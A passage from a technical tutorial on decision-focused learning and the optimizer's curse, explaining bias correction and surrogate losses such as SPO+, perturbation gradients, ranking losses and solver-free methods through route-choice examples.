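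That condition is hard to meet. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking where the probability distributions come from. Suppose the company assumes equal signal and noise variance, but the noise variance is actually three times the signal variance. It should keep a quarter of each deviation from the mean but keeps half. With ten routes and the same spread of true times as before, it still announces a time that is 1.5 minutes too short on average. Without any correction the gap would be 4.6 minutes, so a correction based on the wrong noise model can still help. An error in the prior mean also biases the forecasts. If the routes average 14 minutes instead of 12, moving each forecast halfway toward 12 makes the corrected forecasts a minute too low on average.

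With many similar options, the data can supply part of the prior. The variance of the forecasts across routes is the sum of the signal variance and the noise variance, so subtracting a known noise variance gives an estimate of the signal variance. A hierarchical model estimates the prior and the individual values together. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a 2007 article that applied such a model to the same problem and overlapped heavily with Smith and Winkler's. A single prior for all options can shrink an exceptional one too much. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) therefore gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor and places another prior on those factors.

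### Estimating the bias without holding out data

A common way to avoid overestimating a decision's performance is to hold out some of the data, choose the decision using the rest, and evaluate it on the held-out part. *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) shows why this works badly when a problem has many unknown parameters and only a few observations of each.

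In their example, a decision maker can accept any number of 100 projects. Fourteen are worth 1 and 86 are worth −1, but the decision maker sees only three noisy observations of each project and accepts every project whose observations have a positive average. The table shows the results averaged over a million simulations.

| Estimate | Value of the accepted projects |
|---|---|
| Modeled value | 18.36 |
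| Cross-validation | −1.86 |
| Gupta and colleagues' correction | 2.95 |
| True value | 2.97 |

The modeled value is more than 14, which is all that even perfect knowledge would yield. Cross-validation chooses projects using two observations, tests the choice on the third, and averages over the three ways of doing this. Its estimate is almost exactly right for a decision based on two observations, but the actual decision uses all three, and with so little data the third makes a large difference. Anyone who trusted cross-validation would conclude that accepting no projects is better and give up a gain of about 3.

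Gupta and colleagues use all the data to make the decision, then estimate how much noise has inflated its modeled value. This inflation is the sum of the errors in the accepted projects' estimates. It is also the rate at which the modeled optimum would rise if all the errors grew in proportion, because a small change in an accepted project's estimate changes the total by the same amount, while a small change in a rejected project's estimate has no effect.

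Nobody knows the errors, so nobody can enlarge them directly. But if they are normal with a known variance, an estimate with an enlarged error has the same distribution as the original estimate with a little fresh noise added. The method therefore adds random noise to one estimate at a time, solves the problem again, and records how much the modeled optimum changes on average. When the optimizer uses the estimates $Z$ directly, the correction is

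$$D = \sum_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[V(Z + \delta_j e_j)\right] - V(Z)}{h \sqrt{\nu_j}}.$$

Here $V$ is the modeled optimum, $\nu_j$ is one divided by the error variance of estimate $j$, and $h$ is a small step size. The vector $e_j$ restricts the change to estimate $j$, and the added noise $\delta_j$ has variance $h^2 + 2h/\sqrt{\nu_j}$. Gupta and colleagues call $D$ the Variance Gradient Correction, and subtracting it from the modeled value gives the corrected estimate.

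The method needs unbiased estimates, roughly normal errors of known size, a linear objective and a known feasible set. It also needs a large problem in which changing one estimate affects only a small part of the decision, so that random errors in the correction average out. Choosing among a hundred separate projects fits this description well, but routing a single van may not, because one changed travel time can move the van onto entirely different roads.

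Debiased estimates can also help choose between decision rules. Gupta and colleagues tested this on the placement and dispatch of drones that carry defibrillators to cardiac arrests in Ontario. They built the true response times from real data and added simulated forecast errors. Each candidate rule shrank the forecasts toward a default of sending a drone wherever it could arrive within a set time, with less precise forecasts shrunk more. The rule with the best debiased performance estimate saved 1.43% more time overall than the rule picked by cross-validation with half the data held out. It saved 13.8% more for patients over 600 seconds from a depot and did less than 1% worse for closer patients. Holding out less data narrowed the difference for distant patients, but cross-validation still did worse at every split they tried.

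### When the forecasts themselves are biased

So far we have assumed that every forecast is right on average before selection. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examine what happens when that assumption fails. They call the optimizer's curse the "winner's curse." A popular safeguard is to train one model to choose decisions and a second model, on separate data, to evaluate them. The two models' random errors are then independent, so the errors that inflate the first model's estimate for the chosen decision don't carry over to the second.

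A second model fitted to different data can still repeat a systematic error, though. Suppose the time to cross a bridge rises slowly with rainfall and then steeply in a storm, but the model can fit only a straight line. Storms are rare, so the line fits most mornings well, and a second line fitted to a different set of mornings will be nearly the same. Both lines will underestimate the crossing time in a storm, even with more data of the same kind. If the van is sent over the bridge because of the first line's estimate, checking against the second will make that choice look correct.

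A more flexible model could follow the curve, but it would need regularization, which prevents overfitting by limiting how closely the model fits the data. Regularization pulls predictions toward a default where data are scarce, and the optimizer can exploit the resulting bias in the same way. Bastani and colleagues construct examples in which the false gain is arbitrarily large even though the model is accurate on held-out data, the model family is well-specified, past decisions were random and the evaluation uses a separate sample.

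They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data that closely resembled a real program except that no assignment could beat a random one. A model still predicted employment gains of around 60% from the optimized assignment. Published estimates for this problem, which also relied on models, range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that a predicted gain of that size is weak evidence of a real one. The real programs may still produce gains, and one of the original research teams has since established some with a method that doesn't depend on a model. Of 55 recent papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, all but two relied on a model to evaluate them.

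Where feasible, Bastani and colleagues recommend using inverse probability weighting instead. This method can evaluate a new policy with data from a past trial that assigned treatments at random with known probabilities. It takes the people who happened to receive the treatment the policy would give them, and weights their actual outcomes by one divided by the probability of that treatment. The estimate is unbiased as long as the policy was chosen without using these outcomes. But its variance can be high, especially with many treatments, because few people will have received the one the policy picks.

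### Choosing decisions that can be verified

The same team's *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* takes this weakness into account when choosing the policy. The usual approach maximizes predicted improvement, but this method also considers the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by the standard error of the later evaluation. It computes the policies for which neither quantity can rise without lowering the other, and the decision maker picks one. A policy may randomize, for instance by giving a person one message with 70% probability and another with 30%.

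With one treatment and a control group, the solution starts from the treatment probabilities used in the trial. It shifts each person's probability in the direction of the predicted benefit, in proportion to the predicted effect divided by the variance of its estimate, and stops at 0 or 1. People whose outcomes are hard to predict stay close to the trial's probabilities, so they add little noise to the comparison.

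The team applied the method to a trial that tested 22 text messages about flu vaccination on 680,000 pharmacy patients, with a control group that received none. The model predicted that sending each patient the message with the highest predicted benefit for them would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On about 203,000 held-out patients, the weighted estimate of the increase was 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. Only about one patient in 22 had received the message that the policy would have chosen.

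One of the new policies also had an estimated increase of about 3.5%, but this one was significant at the 95% level. It gave just under half of the patients a fixed message and randomized the message for the rest. A more cautious policy achieved half the improvement and was significant at the 99% level. In this trial, the method therefore gave stronger evidence of an improvement, without any sign that the improvement was larger. The model's predictions for the new policies were still far too high, because the method changes which decision the optimizer picks but doesn't change the predictions.

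The team also ran refugee simulations in which the true effect of placement was known. When the choice of city had a small effect on employment, the policy with the highest predicted value showed no significant improvement. The new method found policies with similar gains that were significant at up to the 99% level. When the choice of city had no effect, the model still predicted large gains, but none of the new policies showed a significant improvement on held-out data.

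## How is a model trained for decision quality?

The obvious loss for decision-focused learning is regret, but the standard training method fails with it.

Most models learn by gradient descent. The training program works out how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly, then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the earlier example with two routes, suppose the true times are 10 and 12 minutes and the forecast is 11 and 9. The van takes route 2, and the regret is 2 minutes. If a small step changes the forecast to 10.9 and 9.1, the van still takes route 2 and the regret is still 2. The gradient is zero, so training stops while the van is still taking the slower route.

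Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems*, trace this to one factor in the chain rule. For a model with parameters $\theta$,

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{regret}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial\, \text{regret}}{\partial w^*} \cdot \frac{\partial w^*}{\partial \hat{c}} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{c}}{\partial \theta}.$$

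The first factor describes how the cost depends on the decision, and the last describes how the forecast depends on the parameters. Both are easy to compute. The middle factor describes how the decision responds to the forecast. In a linear program, or a problem with whole-number decisions, it is zero everywhere except at the boundaries between regions, where it is undefined.

Minimizing regret is also hard without gradients. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that regret includes the 0-1 loss as a special case, so finding the model with the lowest regret on past data is at least as hard as finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes. That problem is NP-hard in many cases, which means no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time.

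Researchers have therefore looked for losses and gradients to use in place of regret. Many of these require solving an optimization problem for every training example on every pass through the data. With 1,000 examples and 100 passes, that is 100,000 solver calls, so the number of calls often determines whether a method is practical.

### SPO+, a convex loss that never falls below regret

The best-known surrogate loss is SPO+, from Elmachtoub and Grigas. Write $z^*(c)$ for the lowest cost that any feasible decision has under the cost vector $c$. Then

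$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat{c}, c) = \max_{w \in S} (c - 2\hat{c})^\top w + 2\hat{c}^\top w^*(c) - z^*(c).$$

To derive it, start from the regret, $c^\top w^*(\hat{c}) - z^*(c)$. Subtract $\alpha$ times the modeled cost of the chosen decision and add it back:

$$\text{regret} = (c - \alpha\hat{c})^\top w^*(\hat{c}) + \alpha z^*(\hat{c}) - z^*(c).$$

The next step is to replace the chosen decision in the first term with whichever feasible decision makes that term largest. This can only raise the total, and Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that for a linear program it leaves the total unchanged once $\alpha$ is large enough. The third step is to set $\alpha = 2$. Regret doesn't depend on the scale of the forecast, so $\alpha$ mainly determines how large the model's predictions become. The last step is to replace $z^*(\hat{c})$, the lowest modeled cost, with $\hat{c}^\top w^*(c)$, the modeled cost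 of the truly best decision, which can't be lower. The result is convex in the forecast, so if the model is linear, gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

For the forecast of 11 and 9 minutes, the vector $c - 2\hat{c}$ is $(-12, -6)$, so the first term is −6. The second term is 22 and the last, which is subtracted, is 10. The SPO+ loss is therefore 6, while the regret is 2. The final replacement accounts for the whole difference by adding 4, which is twice the two minutes by which the model predicts the wrong route to be faster.

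Unlike regret, SPO+ has a useful slope at this forecast. One subgradient (a slope that exists even where a convex function has a kink) is

$$2\left(w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat{c} - c)\right).$$

Here $2\hat{c} - c$ is $(12, 6)$, so route 2 is the better choice and the subgradient is $2\,((1,0) - (0,1)) = (2, -2)$. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, lowering the first forecast and raising the second. A step of size 0.6 changes the forecasts to 9.8 and 10.2 minutes, so the van takes route 1. In practice, the same parameters produce the forecasts for every morning, so each update is a compromise between mornings.

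With only two routes, the formula becomes much simpler. Let $d$ be the true lead of the faster route, in minutes, and $\hat{d}$ the lead that the model predicts for that same route, which is negative if the model prefers the other one. Then

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}} = \max(0,\; d - 2\hat{d}).$$

| Forecast | Predicted lead of route 1 | Regret | SPO+ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 9 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
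| 13 and 12 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 10 and 10.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 181 |

SPO+ is zero when the predicted lead is at least half the true one, so training continues to widen a correct lead that is narrower than that. The formula has the same shape as the hinge loss, which is used to train support vector machines, a classic type of classifier. SPO+ depends only on the difference between the forecasts, so a forecast of 101 and 102 minutes also has an SPO+ loss of zero, and its disappointment is −91 minutes.

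### What the consistency theorem assumes

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ leads to the right decisions under ideal conditions, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function of the features. Predicting the average cost vector then minimizes the average SPO+ loss, as long as the average costs have a single best decision and the costs, given the features, have a density that is positive everywhere and symmetric about the mean. Normally distributed noise satisfies the density conditions.

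The two-route example shows the role of symmetry and why $\alpha$ is 2. Suppose route 1 is faster on average, but its true lead $d$ varies from morning to morning. Mornings with a lead above $2\hat{d}$ push the predicted lead up, and mornings when route 1 is slower push it down equally hard. If the distribution is symmetric about a mean of $\bar{d}$, leads above $2\bar{d}$ are as common as leads below zero, so the pushes balance at $\hat{d} = \bar{d}$.

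Without symmetry, SPO+ can lead to choosing the route that is faster on most mornings over the one that is faster on average. If route 1 is one minute slower on 60% of mornings and ten minutes faster on the other 40%, it is 3.4 minutes faster on average. But the average SPO+ loss is lowest at a predicted lead of −0.5 minutes for route 1, so the van takes route 2. Route 2 has an average regret of 4 minutes, compared with 0.6 for route 1. Minimizing squared error would give a predicted lead of 3.4 minutes, and the van would correctly take route 1. Elmachtoub and Grigas give counterexamples showing that neither symmetry nor a continuous density is enough alone.

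Squared error leads to the right decisions under the same ideal conditions, and it doesn't need the symmetry assumption. The theorem therefore shows that SPO+ is a reasonable loss, but it gives no reason to prefer SPO+ over squared error. Any such reason has to come from cases where the model can't represent the true relationship between the inputs and the quantities being predicted.

SPO+ works with any solver that returns an optimal decision, including solvers for integer programs. The training code can compute $w^*(c)$ once per example before training starts, but $w^*(2\hat{c} - c)$ changes with the forecast and needs a new solver call each time. Alternatively, when the forecasting model is linear and the decision problem is a linear program, duality turns the entire training task into a single large linear program, which suits small and medium datasets.

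### Perturbation-gradient losses

Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, obtain a loss that comes closer to regret as the data grow. Let $V(\hat{c})$ be the modeled optimum, the lowest cost under the forecast. Add a small multiple $h$ of the true costs to the forecast. As long as the decision stays the same, the modeled optimum rises by $h$ times $c^\top w^*(\hat{c})$, which is the realized cost of the chosen decision. The realized cost is thus the slope of $V$ in the direction of the true costs, and two values of $V$ are enough to estimate a slope:

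$$\text{backward: } \frac{V(\hat{c}) - V(\hat{c} - hc)}{h}, \qquad \text{central: } \frac{V(\hat{c} + hc) - V(\hat{c} - hc)}{2h}.$$

For the forecast of 11 and 9 minutes and $h = 2$, the shifted forecasts are $(31, 33)$ and $(-9, -15)$. Their optimal values are 31 and −15, so the central estimate is $46/4 = 11.5$ minutes, close to the realized 12. The gradient is the difference between the shifted decisions divided by $2h$, which is $(0.25, -0.25)$, so gradient descent again lowers the first forecast and raises the second. A smaller step makes the loss more accurate but also flatter. With $h = 0.5$, the estimate is exactly 12, but route 2 is optimal for both shifted forecasts, so the gradient is zero.

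The backward version has a zero gradient at this forecast for every $h$, because subtracting the true costs only makes route 2 look better. Its gradient can be nonzero when a forecast favors the right route by a small margin, so training depends on such mornings to move the parameters. The backward version does have the advantage of never falling below the realized cost. Black-box differentiation, an older method by Pogančić and colleagues, amounts to a forward difference. Gupta and Huang show that the forward difference underestimates the cost of decisions, and suggest that this bias might explain the method's poor results in benchmarks.

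In their main theorem, Gupta and Huang prove that the model minimizing the backward loss has regret that approaches the lowest possible for its model family as the dataset grows, if $h$ shrinks at a suitable rate and the predictions vary smoothly enough. This holds even if the family is misspecified, and they know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for a differentiable surrogate. But perturbation-gradient losses aren't convex, so gradient descent may not find that minimizer. Training with these losses also takes two solver calls per example on each pass.

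### Differentiating through the optimizer

When the objective is curved, the decision changes gradually with the forecast, and the middle factor of the chain rule is no longer zero. Suppose the company sends many vans, a share $w_1$ on route 1 and a share $w_2$ on route 2, and crowding adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ to the cost. The best share for route 1 is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\hat{c}_2 - \hat{c}_1}{2\lambda},$$

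as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 4$ and a forecast of 11 and 9 minutes, a quarter of the vans take route 1. Each extra minute in that route's forecast lowers its share by an eighth.

Larger problems have no such formula for the solution, but the conditions that an optimal solution satisfies are enough. Let $\varphi$ be the curved part of the objective, $J$ the matrix of the active constraints (those that hold with equality at the solution), $b$ their limits and $y$ their multipliers. Then

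$$\nabla\varphi(w) + \hat{c} + J^\top y = 0, \qquad Jw = b.$$

If the forecast changes slightly, the solution has to change so that both equations still hold. Differentiating them gives a system of linear equations for the change in the decision. In 2017, Amos and Kolter built this calculation for quadratic programs into OptNet, a neural network component. Donti and colleagues use the same approach in their task-based learning.

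Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, show that the resulting gradient has a simple form. If $H$ is the curvature of the objective at the solution, then

$$\nabla_{\hat{c}}\, \text{regret} = H^{-1}\left(\hat{c} - c - J^\top u\right),$$

where $u$ is the vector that makes $J$ times the gradient equal to zero.

The gradient of squared error is proportional to the prediction error $\hat{c} - c$. The gradient of regret starts from the same error but subtracts $J^\top u$, the part that can't affect the decision. In the van example, the error is $(1, -3)$. The only active constraint is that the shares add up to 1, so the subtraction removes the average error of −1, common to both routes, and leaves $(2, -2)$. Dividing by the curvature of 4 gives $(0.5, -0.5)$. The formula holds as long as a small change in the forecast doesn't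 change which constraints are active.

A linear program has no curvature, so Wilder and colleagues add a small quadratic penalty to the objective during training. In the van example, this means treating the crowding cost as real. Choosing the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, involves a trade-off. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same forecast, the smoothed optimizer sends every van down route 2. Small changes in the forecast leave route 1's share at zero, so the gradient is zero too. A large $\lambda$ makes the gradient nonzero, but the model then learns forecasts that suit a company that divides its vans between the routes, while the real company has to pick one.

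Lee and colleagues find that the gradient can stay weak over large regions even after smoothing. Their method, PEAR, therefore adds back some of the error that the filter removed, in proportion to the size of the remaining gradient. This helps when the gradient is weak, but by their formula it adds nothing when the gradient is exactly zero.

Random noise can also smooth the optimizer. Berthet and colleagues (2020) add noise to the forecast many times, solve the problem each time and average the decisions. If the noise on each route has a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the forecast of 11 and 9 leads to route 1 in 24% of the draws. This share changes smoothly with the forecast and never becomes completely flat. The gradient of the associated loss, the perturbed Fenchel-Young loss, is the truly best decision minus the average noisy decision, here $(1, 0) - (0.24, 0.76) = (0.76, -0.76)$. Training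 with this loss requires only a record of the best decisions, not the true costs, but each draw takes a solver call.

The penalty or noise is usually used only during training. Afterward, the company gives the forecast to the exact optimizer, which picks a single route for the van. The model has therefore been trained with a slightly different optimizer from the one used in practice. Weaker smoothing narrows this difference but also brings back the flat regions.

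Differentiating through the optimizer is slow, because each example requires a solver call and then a second calculation for the gradient. Lee and colleagues timed several methods on portfolios of large American stocks, a quadratic problem. Training took 322 seconds with CvxpyLayers, a general-purpose tool (87.4% regret), 148 seconds with an implementation of OptNet (87.9%) and 122 seconds with PEAR (85.4%). Training on squared error took 33 seconds (90.8%). Regret for the three decision-focused methods varied by about 7 points between runs, so the test is better evidence about training time than about decision quality.

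### Ranking the feasible decisions

Regret is zero if the decision that is actually best has the lowest modeled cost. A training method can therefore compare the modeled costs of different decisions. These costs change smoothly with the forecast, so gradients don't have to pass through the optimizer. In *Decision-Focused Learning: Through the Lens of Learning to Rank*, Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues (2022) treat this as a ranking problem, like a search engine's task of putting the most relevant pages first.

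There are usually too many feasible decisions to rank them all, so the method ranks only a pool of them. The pool starts with the best decision for each training example. During training, the program calls the solver for a random fraction of the forecasts and adds the resulting decisions to the pool. In tests by Berden and colleagues, a method of this type called the solver for 5% of the examples on each pass.

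Several losses can compare the decisions $v$ in the pool. A pointwise loss is the average of $(\hat{c}^\top v - c^\top v)^2$, the squared difference between each decision's modeled and true cost. A pairwise loss compares the best decision $w^*(c)$ with each of the others and penalizes the wrong order:

$$\max\left(0,\; \nu + \hat{c}^\top w^*(c) - \hat{c}^\top v\right),$$

where $\nu$ is a margin of safety. A pairwise-difference loss is the squared error in the predicted gap between two decisions.

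Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues compare the losses on a small example. A company can accept neither, either or both of two jobs. Their true costs are 2 and −5, so it should accept only the second, which makes money. One forecast of the costs is −1 and 1, and another is 5 and −11. The table gives the losses with a margin of zero, summed over the decisions or pairs.

| Loss | Forecast of −1 and 1 | Forecast of 5 and −11 |
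|---|---|---|
| Regret | 7 | 0 |
| Squared error | 45 | 45 |
| Pointwise | 54 | 54 |
| Pairwise difference | 126 | 126 |
| Pairwise | 4 | 0 |

The two forecasts are wrong by the same amounts in opposite directions, so they have the same squared loss. Only the pairwise loss differs between the forecast that leads to the good decision and the one that leads to the bad decision.

The pointwise loss has a different advantage, which is that it directly penalizes the difference between true and modeled cost for each decision in the pool. That difference is the disappointment that would follow if the optimizer chose the decision. The pairwise loss would not penalize adding an hour to the company's forecast for every route.

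The pool is also the approach's weak point because it may not include every feasible decision. A forecast may rank the best decision above everything in the pool, but the optimizer searches all feasible decisions and may find one outside the pool that the forecast ranks even higher. Calling the solver more often makes this less likely but slows training. Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues report that a smaller pool shortened training considerably with little effect on regret.

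### Learning the loss itself

All of these losses are hand-designed. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, instead fit a loss to examples of how forecasts affect decisions. For each training example, they add random noise to the true costs to create a set of hypothetical forecasts. They solve the problem for each one and record the realized cost of the decision. Then they fit a simple function to the results, such as the weighted squared error

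$$\sum_l a_l(\hat{c}_l - c_l)^2, \qquad a_l \ge 0.$$

A road gets a large weight $a_l$ if errors in its forecast tend to make the decision worse. Another version adds products of errors, since errors on two roads can cancel or reinforce each other. A third has separate weights for overestimates and underestimates. If two routes actually take 10 and 12 minutes, overestimating the first by 3 minutes sends the van on the slower route, while underestimating it by 3 minutes doesn't change the choice. Each function is convex and has its minimum at the true costs.

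Once the loss functions have been learned, the model trains on them without any solver calls. Learning them with 100 hypothetical forecasts per example takes as many solver calls as 100 training passes with SPO+. The method needs only decisions and their objective values, and it works with any solver and any objective. On three resource-allocation problems, the learned losses led to better decisions than training for accuracy, and on two of them they also outperformed hand-designed surrogates.

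The fitted function describes regret only near the true costs. Shah and colleagues assume that the model's forecasts will fall there, but a badly misspecified model may produce forecasts far from them. If the noise is so small that the hypothetical forecasts are all within a minute of 10 and 12, none of them changes the route, and the fitted weights are zero. LANCER, a 2023 method by Zharmagambetov and colleagues, alternates between fitting the loss and updating the model, so it can refit the loss near the model's current forecasts.

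*PolyStepOR* (2026) trains a model without computing any gradients. It tries changes to the model's parameters, measures the objective value of the resulting decisions, and uses those values to update the parameters. The method doesn't need examples of optimal decisions to learn from, and it also works when the predictions appear in the constraints.

### Comparing a decision with its neighbors

Much of the work since 2025 tries to take the solver out of training. Berden and colleagues rely on a fact that also underlies the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs: a corner of the feasible set is optimal if and only if no neighboring corner has a lower cost. The pool of decisions for a ranking loss then needs only the neighbors of the best corner, and a forecast that ranks the best corner above all of them is certain to produce the right decision. Their loss, LAVA, is

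$$\sum_{v \,\in\, \text{neighbors of } w^*(c)} \max\left(\hat{c}^\top w^*(c) - \hat{c}^\top v,\; -\epsilon\right).$$

For two routes and a forecast of 11 and 9 minutes, the loss equals 2. Once the right route leads by $\epsilon$, which Berden and colleagues set to 0.1, a larger lead doesn't lower the loss. Without this floor, regret rose from 1.6% to 16.6% on randomly generated linear programs and from 6.0% to 24.3% on a shortest-path problem. An earlier ranking loss by Mulamba and colleagues has no such floor, so training can keep lowering it by widening leads that are already large enough.

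On the random programs and on knapsack problems with 300 items, LAVA trained much faster than SPO+ and the perturbed Fenchel-Young loss, with slightly higher regret. It did worse on shortest paths through a grid of 25 points, which took it the longest even though this was the smallest problem in the comparison. The corners of such problems are degenerate, meaning that many different sets of active constraints describe the same corner, and the search for neighboring corners has to work through a large number of these sets. Lee and colleagues, who ran LAVA on a grid of the same size, also found that it took about as long as SPO+.

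CaVE, by Tang and Khalil, uses the cone of all cost vectors that make the best decision under the true costs optimal. Its loss is based on the angle between the forecast cost vector and the nearest point of that cone. Finding that point requires solving a small quadratic program, which is often easier than solving the original problem.

### A squared error for directions

Both LAVA and CaVE still need the best decision for each training example. If the records contain only costs, somebody has to solve for those decisions first. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, avoid even that. In linear problems, regret doesn't depend on the scale of the forecast, but it grows in proportion to the true costs. A model should therefore learn the direction of the cost vector and pay more attention to examples with large costs. Their loss, which they call WISE,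 is

$$\lVert c \rVert \cdot \left\lVert \hat{c} - \frac{c}{\lVert c \rVert} \right\rVert^2.$$

With enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, the forecast that minimizes the training loss points in the same direction as the average cost vector, so it leads to the best decision. In Wan and Liu's tests on shortest paths through a small grid, training with this loss was 4 to 100 times faster than training with the decision-focused methods they compared it with. It led to lower regret than those methods when a linear model was close to correct, and similar regret when a linear model was far off.

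WISE corrects for the scale of the costs, but its formula doesn't include the feasible set, so like ordinary squared error it can't account for which roads matter in a particular city.

It also means the forecast is no longer in minutes. For true times of 10 and 12 minutes, the target is $(0.64, 0.77)$, so the modeled value for the best route is 0.64 rather than 10. The company would need a second model, or at least a conversion factor, to tell the customer when to expect the van.

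### Prices in place of repeated solutions

Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025), in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, call the solver occasionally and reuse part of its answer. Their method applies to problems in which each item gets one option from a list and the items compete for limited capacity. The solver also produces dual variables for these problems, which give the minimum benefit that justifies using a unit of capacity. Suppose a fast van has room for one of two parcels and would save 8 minutes on the first and 5 on the second. If the dual variable for the space is 6 minutes, only the first parcel is worth loading. Once this value is known, each parcel can be considered separately.

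During training, the method subtracts the current prices from the predicted values and turns the results into probabilities that favor the best option for each item. The loss is the negative of the true value that these probabilities would achieve on average:

$$-\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} y_g^\top\, \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\hat{y}_g - (A^\top\lambda)_g}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $G$ is the set of items, $y_g$ and $\hat{y}_g$ are the true and predicted values of the options for item $g$, $\lambda$ contains the prices, and $A$ records how much capacity each option uses. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and the temperature $\tau$ determines how strongly they favor the highest score. The formula is smooth and contains no optimization problem. Only the prices go out of date as the model changes, so the program re-solves the full problem every $U$ passes. With $U = 20$, the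 solver does a twentieth of the work that SPO+ requires.

In practice, minimizing this loss could inflate the predictions for the most valuable options, especially when capacity was tight. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues therefore subtract the prices from the true values as well and add a squared-error term, which also keeps the predictions closer to the truth.

In tests on simulated assignments of refugees to locations and on a knapsack problem with Irish electricity prices, the method reached low regret much sooner than SPO+ or differentiation through a smoothed optimizer. On the larger instances, the smoothed optimizer eventually achieved slightly lower regret, but took around 100 times as long. The method depends on prices that are informative and fairly stable, and it applies only to problems where one option is chosen for each item.

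### A neural network in place of the solver

In *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection*, Zheng, de Nijs and Lam train a neural network to imitate the optimizer. They apply it to finding the fastest tour through a set of stops when a road may take longer in one direction than in the other. The network takes a table of travel times and returns, for each road, a number between 0 and 1 indicating how strongly the tour should include it. It learns from the travel times alone, using a loss that combines the tour's length with penalties for breaking the tour's rules, such as visiting a stop twice. They then freeze the network and train the forecasting model through it, which the chain rule allows because the network's output changes smoothly with its input.

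After training, the company can give the forecasts to an exact solver, or it can let the network choose the tour too and use a simple procedure to turn the network's output into a valid route. The table shows results for 100 stops, using simulated data and a linear forecasting model that was far too simple to represent the true travel times. Regret is given as a percentage of the best tour's length.

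| Training method | Average regret | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 121.8% | 0.4 seconds |
| SPO+ | 19.2% | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Central perturbation-gradient loss | 47.1% | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Perturbed Fenchel-Young loss | 15.0% | 1 hour 34 minutes |
| CaVE | 32.3% | 5 minutes 38 seconds |
| Neural network, then exact solver | 13.0% | 36 seconds |
| Neural network for training and decisions | 19.9% | 36 seconds |

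Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The training times, which include the time to train the network, differ by too much for this to matter. The perturbation-gradient loss did much worse than SPO+ here, despite its stronger guarantee for misspecified models. That guarantee concerns what happens as the dataset grows, and this dataset had 1,000 examples.

When the network also chose the tours, it took 12 milliseconds per decision, compared with 461 for the exact solver, but regret was about 50% higher. Zheng and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they kept the SPO+ loss but replaced its solver with the network. For 200 stops, this cut training from about 13 hours to 8 minutes and raised average regret from 25.7% to 35.2%.

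## In theory, when does training for decisions beat training for accuracy?

Training with squared error leads to the best decisions in linear problems when data is unlimited and the model is well specified, so decision-focused learning can only do better when one of these conditions fails. It does better when the model is too simple, and it can do better when the cost multiplies several predictions together. When limited data is the only problem, training for accuracy usually leads to better decisions.

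### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose one route takes $x^2$ hours, where the feature $x$ measures rainfall and is uniform between 0 and 2. The company knows that another route always takes one hour. It models the first route's time as a straight line in $x$, so the model is misspecified.

Least squares sets the slope to the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$, which is $\frac{2/3}{1/3} = 2$. The average time is $4/3$ at an average $x$ of 1, so the line is $2x - 2/3$. This line reaches one hour at $x = 5/6$, and the van changes routes there. The true times are equal at $x = 1$. Between these two points the van takes the one-hour route although the other is faster, so the average regret is

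$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{5/6}^{1} (1 - x^2)\, dx \approx 0.013.$$

The line $2x - 1$ reaches one hour at exactly $x = 1$, so it always picks the faster route.

| Line | Average squared error | Van changes routes at | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x - 2/3$ | 0.089 | $x = 5/6$ | 0.013 hours |
| $2x - 1$ | 0.2 | $x = 1$ | 0 |

No line can both eliminate regret and minimize squared error. A line with zero regret must predict one hour at $x = 1$, so it has the form $1 + b(x - 1)$ with a positive slope $b$. Its average squared error is $\frac{1}{5} + \frac{(2-b)^2}{3}$, which is never below 0.2. This is more than twice the squared error of the least-squares line, and in this case the disappointment is larger too.

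Better decisions save only about 47 seconds here, on trips that average 40 minutes with the best choices. More data would not produce this saving, because the least-squares line stays the same however many mornings the company records. But adding $x^2$ as a second feature would make the model well-specified, and least squares would then find the right switching point too.

The loss also depends on how long the alternative route takes. The least-squares line crosses the true curve at $x \approx 0.42$ and $x \approx 1.58$. If the alternative route took 0.18 or 2.49 hours, the van would change routes at one of these crossings, and the same badly fitting line would cause no regret.

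### When the model is right, accuracy learns faster

Hu and colleagues prove that, for linear problems with a well-specified model, plugging in accurate predictions reaches low regret with less data than training on regret directly, and they use a one-dimensional example to explain why.

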